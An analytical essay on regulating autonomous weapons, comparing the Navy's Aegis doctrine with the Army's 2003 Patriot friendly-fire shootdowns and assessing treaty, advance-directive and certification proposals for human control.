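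Supporters of a treaty probably want to regulate ship defenses rather than ban them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups define autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, as those that select and engage targets from sensor data. Auto-Special fits that definition, but the groups ask states to prohibit only certain systems and regulate the others. Julien Thoni, president of the November conference, told reporters that the next two years of work would sort weapons in a similar way, Yeni Şafak reports. At least 60 countries have operated air defenses with some automation, by Bode and Watts's count. Many of them probably support the treaty, and they have a reason not to ban their own equipment.

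### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limit all others by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. A careful Aegis crew could meet many of these requirements, though less easily in a long or intense fight.

| Proposed limit | How a crew could meet it | Where it might fall short |
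|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Write the rule for fast, low-flying missiles | A friendly jet may fly the same way |
| Area | Restrict the rule by range and direction | The area moves with the ship, perhaps into an air route |
| Duration | Activate the rule only during an attack | The crew may expect attacks for months |
| Supervision | Keep an officer at the firing key and another ready to abort | Nobody can check every shot in a saturation attack |

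During the November meeting, the Red Cross repeated that states should never hand "life-and-death decisions" to machines, according to the Los Angeles Times. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so letting a computer shoot it down does not hand over a decision to kill someone. But if the computer fires on a track that turns out to be a crewed aircraft, the result is what the Red Cross wants to prevent. The humanitarian case for allowing Auto-Special therefore depends on how well the ship can tell missiles from aircraft.

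The US exemption already contains versions of three of the four limits: materiel targets, local defense and operator supervision. It has no fixed limit on duration, although it covers only time-critical or saturation attacks. The larger disagreement is over legal force. Under US policy, these are conditions for skipping a review, and the Pentagon can change or waive them. The Red Cross wants such limits in a treaty, where a government at war could not waive them for itself.

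## Is Aegis a good model for other autonomous weapons?

Scharre argues in his 2018 book that Aegis is a good model because its crews can let a computer fire without giving up control over what it fires at. Nobody can judge a contact properly in five seconds, so the crew makes the judgment beforehand and turns it into rules. He makes his case mostly by contrast with the Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

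A ship's doctrine statements record what its captain wants it to do. The crew writes and tests them locally, a senior officer activates them, and an officer with a key can still cut the weapons off. Each step can catch mistakes that earlier ones missed. Scharre concludes that Aegis automation captures the decisions of the people who operate the ship in combat, while Patriot's was largely meant to replace them.

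Advocates can also point to other dangerous work that the Navy does safely. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then began a strict inspection program called SUBSAFE. In 2003 a rear admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the program. Scharre writes that lessons from SUBSAFE and from aircraft carrier decks have shaped how the Navy operates Aegis. The SUBSAFE record is good evidence that discipline can prevent accidents for decades, but submarine inspectors, unlike an Aegis crew in combat, did not face an enemy trying to deceive them. Scharre also noted that almost 30 years had passed without another accident like the Vincennes shootdown, but the Gettysburg shootdown came six years after his book.

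### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the system queried the jet by IFF and got no reply, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the jet.

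A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire. Her equipment was older than what she had trained on, and she had no data link to other Patriot units. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this appears to mean that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The Tornado's IFF had failed, possibly because of a power fault. According to Scharre, the battery had also not loaded the codes it needed to read a reply, so a working transponder might not have helped. The British board of inquiry also criticized the crew's training. It described Patriot crews as trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to findings reposted on a pilots' forum (*Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*). The board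 thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if this crew had waited.

Accounts of how long they could have waited vary widely. FlightGlobal reports that the crew had less than a minute to decide and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, gives three minutes from the false classification to the jet's destruction. The advocacy group ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. ARI's figure is very hard to believe, because FlightGlobal puts the jet 25 km away when the missile hit it. Even if the crew had fired instantly, the missile would have had to average more than seven times the speed of sound to cover that distance in ten seconds. Lack of time was probably a smaller part of the problem than ARI suggests.

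The second shootdown came on 2 April. After the first, commanders had ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. A radar then displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from another Patriot radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says he only wanted to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and two interceptors launched at once. They found no missile at the predicted spot, locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working, and the Patriot radar correctly showed his jet as an aircraft.

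An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight. Scharre writes that investigators found no one at fault. Both accounts could be true if the Army never issued the reprimand.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements. Two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, all of which Patriot stopped. Scharre reports three out of 12, or 25 percent, but his third case is an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

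### What Hawley found

Hawley, the Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of why its crews had not been more vigilant. He traces part of the problem to the automatic mode's logic, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning jets. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to trust the mode after it appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

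Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. More than a decade later, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

After the 1991 war, the Army gave its Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The training emphasized "rote drills", which prepared crews for routine engagements but not for an unusual track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. The Tornado shootdown supports this, because the lieutenant could refuse the shot but had little basis for doing so.

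The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, taught crews to question its classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But as of 2017, according to Hawley, the training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against large missile attacks. He sets three conditions for using it prudently: crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, they must practice on hard cases, and developers must be able to change the design after seeing how people use it. Aegis crews arguably meet the first two better than Patriot crews did. But Hawley doubts that any amount of training makes people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous system. If he is right, Aegis's advantage comes much more from what crews do before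 they activate a rule than from how they watch it afterwards.

### How Patriot differed from Aegis

| | Aegis, as Galluch described it | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | Manual and three kinds of doctrine, set separately for each statement | Semi-automatic or automatic, set separately for each type of threat |
| Who wrote the firing rules | The ship's crew, for that deployment | The designers, years earlier |
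| Who could authorize firing | The captain, or a tactical action officer with written authority | A lieutenant in the first case, an officer at battalion headquarters in the second |
| Experience | 18 years when Galluch took command | Newly trained, in the first case |
| Cutoff | A key that disconnects the weapons | Launchers on standby, after the first shootdown |

Local testing would probably have helped Patriot more than anything else in the table. If the crew of the battery in Kuwait had watched friendly jets land for a few days with the launchers disabled, they might have seen the computer label one as a missile. Testers had already found this fault, but the Army had not fixed it or taught crews about it. The false track would have been harder to find because it probably depended on how the units had lined up along the road to Baghdad, and they were moving.

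The cutoff on its own would not have saved White. Launchers on standby are much like an Aegis firing key at red, and the battalion officer's order to bring them to ready was like a tactical action officer turning the key to green. An Aegis officer who turned the key without knowing that an Auto-Special statement was active could cause the same accident. Aegis crews are better protected mainly because they write the statements and activate them on purpose, so they are more likely to know which are active.

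The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Patriot, because it sets a demonstration of Aegis by the head of the Aegis school against Patriot's worst two weeks. The differences are smaller when Aegis's own failures are considered. The captain of Vincennes had far more experience than the lieutenant in Kuwait, and still fired on an airliner. The watch on Gettysburg, like the crew in Kuwait, could not rely on IFF.

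### Can other forces meet the standard?

Hawley told Scharre that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes, and that the Navy had spent heavily on learning how to avoid one. Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea, so they learn how well they are doing. Patriot crews mostly monitor quiet screens, and in Hawley's view they train in a "sham environment" that hides their weaknesses.

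Hawley doubted that the Army could do as well. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so a commander who makes the training harder may appear to be doing worse. He called the Army "too sloppy an organization" for the rigor these systems need. He expected even less of Russia, because of its record of tolerating casualties and friendly fire.

These are the judgments of one expert, though a well-placed one, and his view of Russia is an extrapolation. His argument about the incentive is more persuasive, because the incentive could affect any force that has to report how many crews are ready. The Gettysburg shootdown suggests that the Navy also has trouble keeping to its own standard, since the cruiser had barely trained with its carrier group. Another country could copy the Aegis software more easily than the training, the daily practice and the fear of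 another Vincennes.

### A narrow task at sea

Aegis also has an easier task than many proposed weapons. An attacking missile differs from most harmless objects in ways that radar can measure, such as speed, height and course. At sea there is usually little else nearby, and the crew is aboard the ship, with its screens and firing key wired to the weapons. A weapon that targets vehicles in a town has none of these advantages, and speed and height can't be used to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's.

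Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons could match Aegis's reliability. Organizations with few accidents learn from long experience in the same conditions, but war is unusual and the enemy works to create surprises. These organizations also depend on people to adapt to unexpected events, and a weapon out of contact has no one to do that.

An advocate could reply that other forces should copy the method only for tasks that suit it. On this view, a commander who cannot write a rule that separates targets from everything else should not use automatic fire. The principle is sensible and answers the objection, but it makes Aegis a model for relatively few weapons. The model would cover defenses against missiles and perhaps drones, and exclude much of what militaries want autonomy for.

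The open sea is also less simple than it sounds. Vincennes was under an air route, and both crews mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker. If trained crews can misidentify aircraft, a weapon that has to tell trucks apart will probably make such mistakes more often.

### Does accepting Aegis lower the standard?

Bode and Watts worry that because governments accept air defenses that leave a person only a few seconds to object, they may come to regard this as adequate control everywhere. ARI makes the same argument.

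In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Deptula, who commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. He lists defenses such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome among the systems already in use, and writes that some of them have shown autonomous weapons to be effective and accurate. But a gun's success against incoming missiles is little evidence that a drone can recognize a soldier who is surrendering. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. However, they can select the wrong target, as Patriot did with the friendly Tornado aircraft.

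The Pentagon's 2023 directive offers some support for the worry, because it extended its exemption for ship defenses to uncrewed vessels, with fewer conditions. But this is one decision, and the Pentagon might have made it even if Aegis had never existed.

Deptula replies that designers can build in whatever human control is appropriate, and that countries which hold back will lose to those that don't. The second point concerns military advantage, not whether the control would be good enough. A better reply is that a precedent can also raise standards. If governments cited Aegis for its procedures, they would have to ask of every new weapon who wrote its rules, who tested them locally and who holds the key, and many weapons would fail. Whether Aegis raises or lowers the standard therefore depends on whether people cite it for those procedures or merely because it can fire by itself.

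### Three other weapons

The table applies the main conditions to three cases: an uncrewed ship that follows written rules like those of Aegis, a swarm of attack drones sent over land, and a crewed ship that uses a learned classifier to decide what is hostile. The third case isolates the effect of the classifier.

| Condition | Uncrewed ship | Drone swarm | Learned classifier on a crewed ship |
|---|---|---|---|
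| The user writes rules that people can read | Survives | Survives for area, time and target type | Survives only for outer limits such as range |
| The crew tests the rules on location, with weapons off | Survives, if the ship sends its data back | Mostly lost | Survives, but reveals less |
| A senior officer activates them | Survives | Survives at launch | Survives |
| People can cut the weapons off | Survives while the radio link works | Lost after launch if the link fails | Survives |
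| Someone aboard can notice faults | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Targets are distinctive, in open surroundings | Survives | Lost | Survives |

**The uncrewed ship** keeps the most, since an officer elsewhere can write, test and activate its rules much as a captain would. The weak point is the link. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage an autonomous weapon can do by mistake depends partly on the time between the failure and someone's correction of it. For a ship with a faulty rule, a rough upper limit on the number of wrongful engagements is the smallest of

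*N*, *M* and *T* ÷ *t*

where *N* is the number of harmless tracks that meet the rule, *M* is the number of engagements the ship has missiles for, *T* is the time until someone stops it, and *t* is the time between engagements. Suppose 12 harmless aircraft meet the rule and the computer can start an engagement every five seconds. A crew that turns the key after 15 seconds limits the damage to three engagements. If an enemy jams the link to an uncrewed ship for ten minutes, the ship could fire on all 12.

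Engineers could make an uncrewed ship disarm itself whenever it loses its communications link. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming, but this may be acceptable if the ship defends only itself, because a hit would kill nobody aboard. With no lives to protect, there is also less reason to let the ship fire automatically. But if the ship guards a crewed carrier, people aboard the carrier could die if it is disarmed.

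With a **drone swarm**, the commander still decides whether to launch but controls little else. The commander can limit the area, the time and the type of target, but it is much harder to predict from a set of rules how hundreds of drones will behave together. The commander also can't leave them over enemy territory for a week with their warheads disabled to see what they would attack. A timer that ends the mission would help, because it works without a radio link.

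A swarm also multiplies errors. Scharre warns that many weapons with the same flaw could all fail at once and cause what he calls mass fratricide. Aegis has some protection because each ship's crew prepares its own doctrine. Two hundred drones with the same bad rule could make 200 wrongful attacks before anyone understood the first. A swarm that only shot down other drones around a base would do better on almost every condition, because the people in charge would be nearby and could test it where they meant to use it.

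**The learned classifier** leaves the captain and the key in place, but the crew can no longer edit part of the rule. ARI gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in images. Engineers trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was little use in Ukraine until they added satellite images from there. A ship's crew might notice a failure like this during local testing, but they would have to wait for someone else to retrain the classifier. The designers would then be back in control of the rule, as with Patriot.

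Displaying a confidence score does not solve the problem, because the score measures how well the image fits what the classifier has learned, and an enemy can imitate that. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a sensor that identifies a cardboard decoy as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence.

A captain could use a classifier more safely by letting it only block shots. The computer would fire if a track met the written rule and the classifier did not classify it as friendly or civilian. The classifier could then never add a shot to those the rule already allowed, although it might block a shot at a real attacker. A drone with a classifier would have neither the crew nor the open sea, so it would fail almost every condition in the table.

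### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes extending rules written in advance to weapons that act too fast for people, or out of contact with them. The proposal is modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would record what an autonomous system may and may not do.

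The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a fast engagement, or speed up a months-long undersea patrol, until people could follow each decision. The directive would set out the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is for, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require the system to keep records for later review. Devitt starts with fairly uncontroversial uses, such as robots that search collapsed mines. The proposal does not endorse any particular weapon, but it would require a country that can justify an autonomous weapon to put the justification in writing.

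Aegis doctrine shows that part of this can work, because captains already approve rules for engagements they will have no time to consider. But the Aegis computer applies a doctrine statement directly, whereas engineers would have to translate much of a directive into software. A commander could sign a careful directive and still launch a weapon that doesn't follow it. The crew would need to test the weapon, as Aegis crews do, not just review the directive.

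The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and will not depart from its directive. That helps if the directive is right, but the machine will also carry out a mistaken one.

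### Certification before purchase

ARI's 2026 proposals would apply earlier, before the government signs a contract. Developers would have to show that an AI weapon meets standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. Each weapon would come with a "model card" listing gaps in its training data, the environments where testers had validated it, its known failures, and the uses it is unsuitable for.

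A card like this might have helped the Patriot crews, since testers already knew that the computer could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. It probably would not have warned them about false tracks from an untested line of radars. For a system like Aegis, reviewers could certify the software that applies doctrine statements, but they could not certify a statement that a captain approves two years later.

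ARI also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. It bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars become aware of their surroundings, so it is a rough guide at best for a combat information center. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude defenses that must fire sooner.

The two Patriot cases show that this might change little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado almost certainly had more than five seconds to decide and fired anyway. Requiring a human decision to fire might have saved White, because the officer who readied the launchers had not meant to fire. But the battery was defending against what looked like a ballistic missile, the kind of threat ARI's exclusion seems designed for. Auto-Special would probably be excluded for the same reason.
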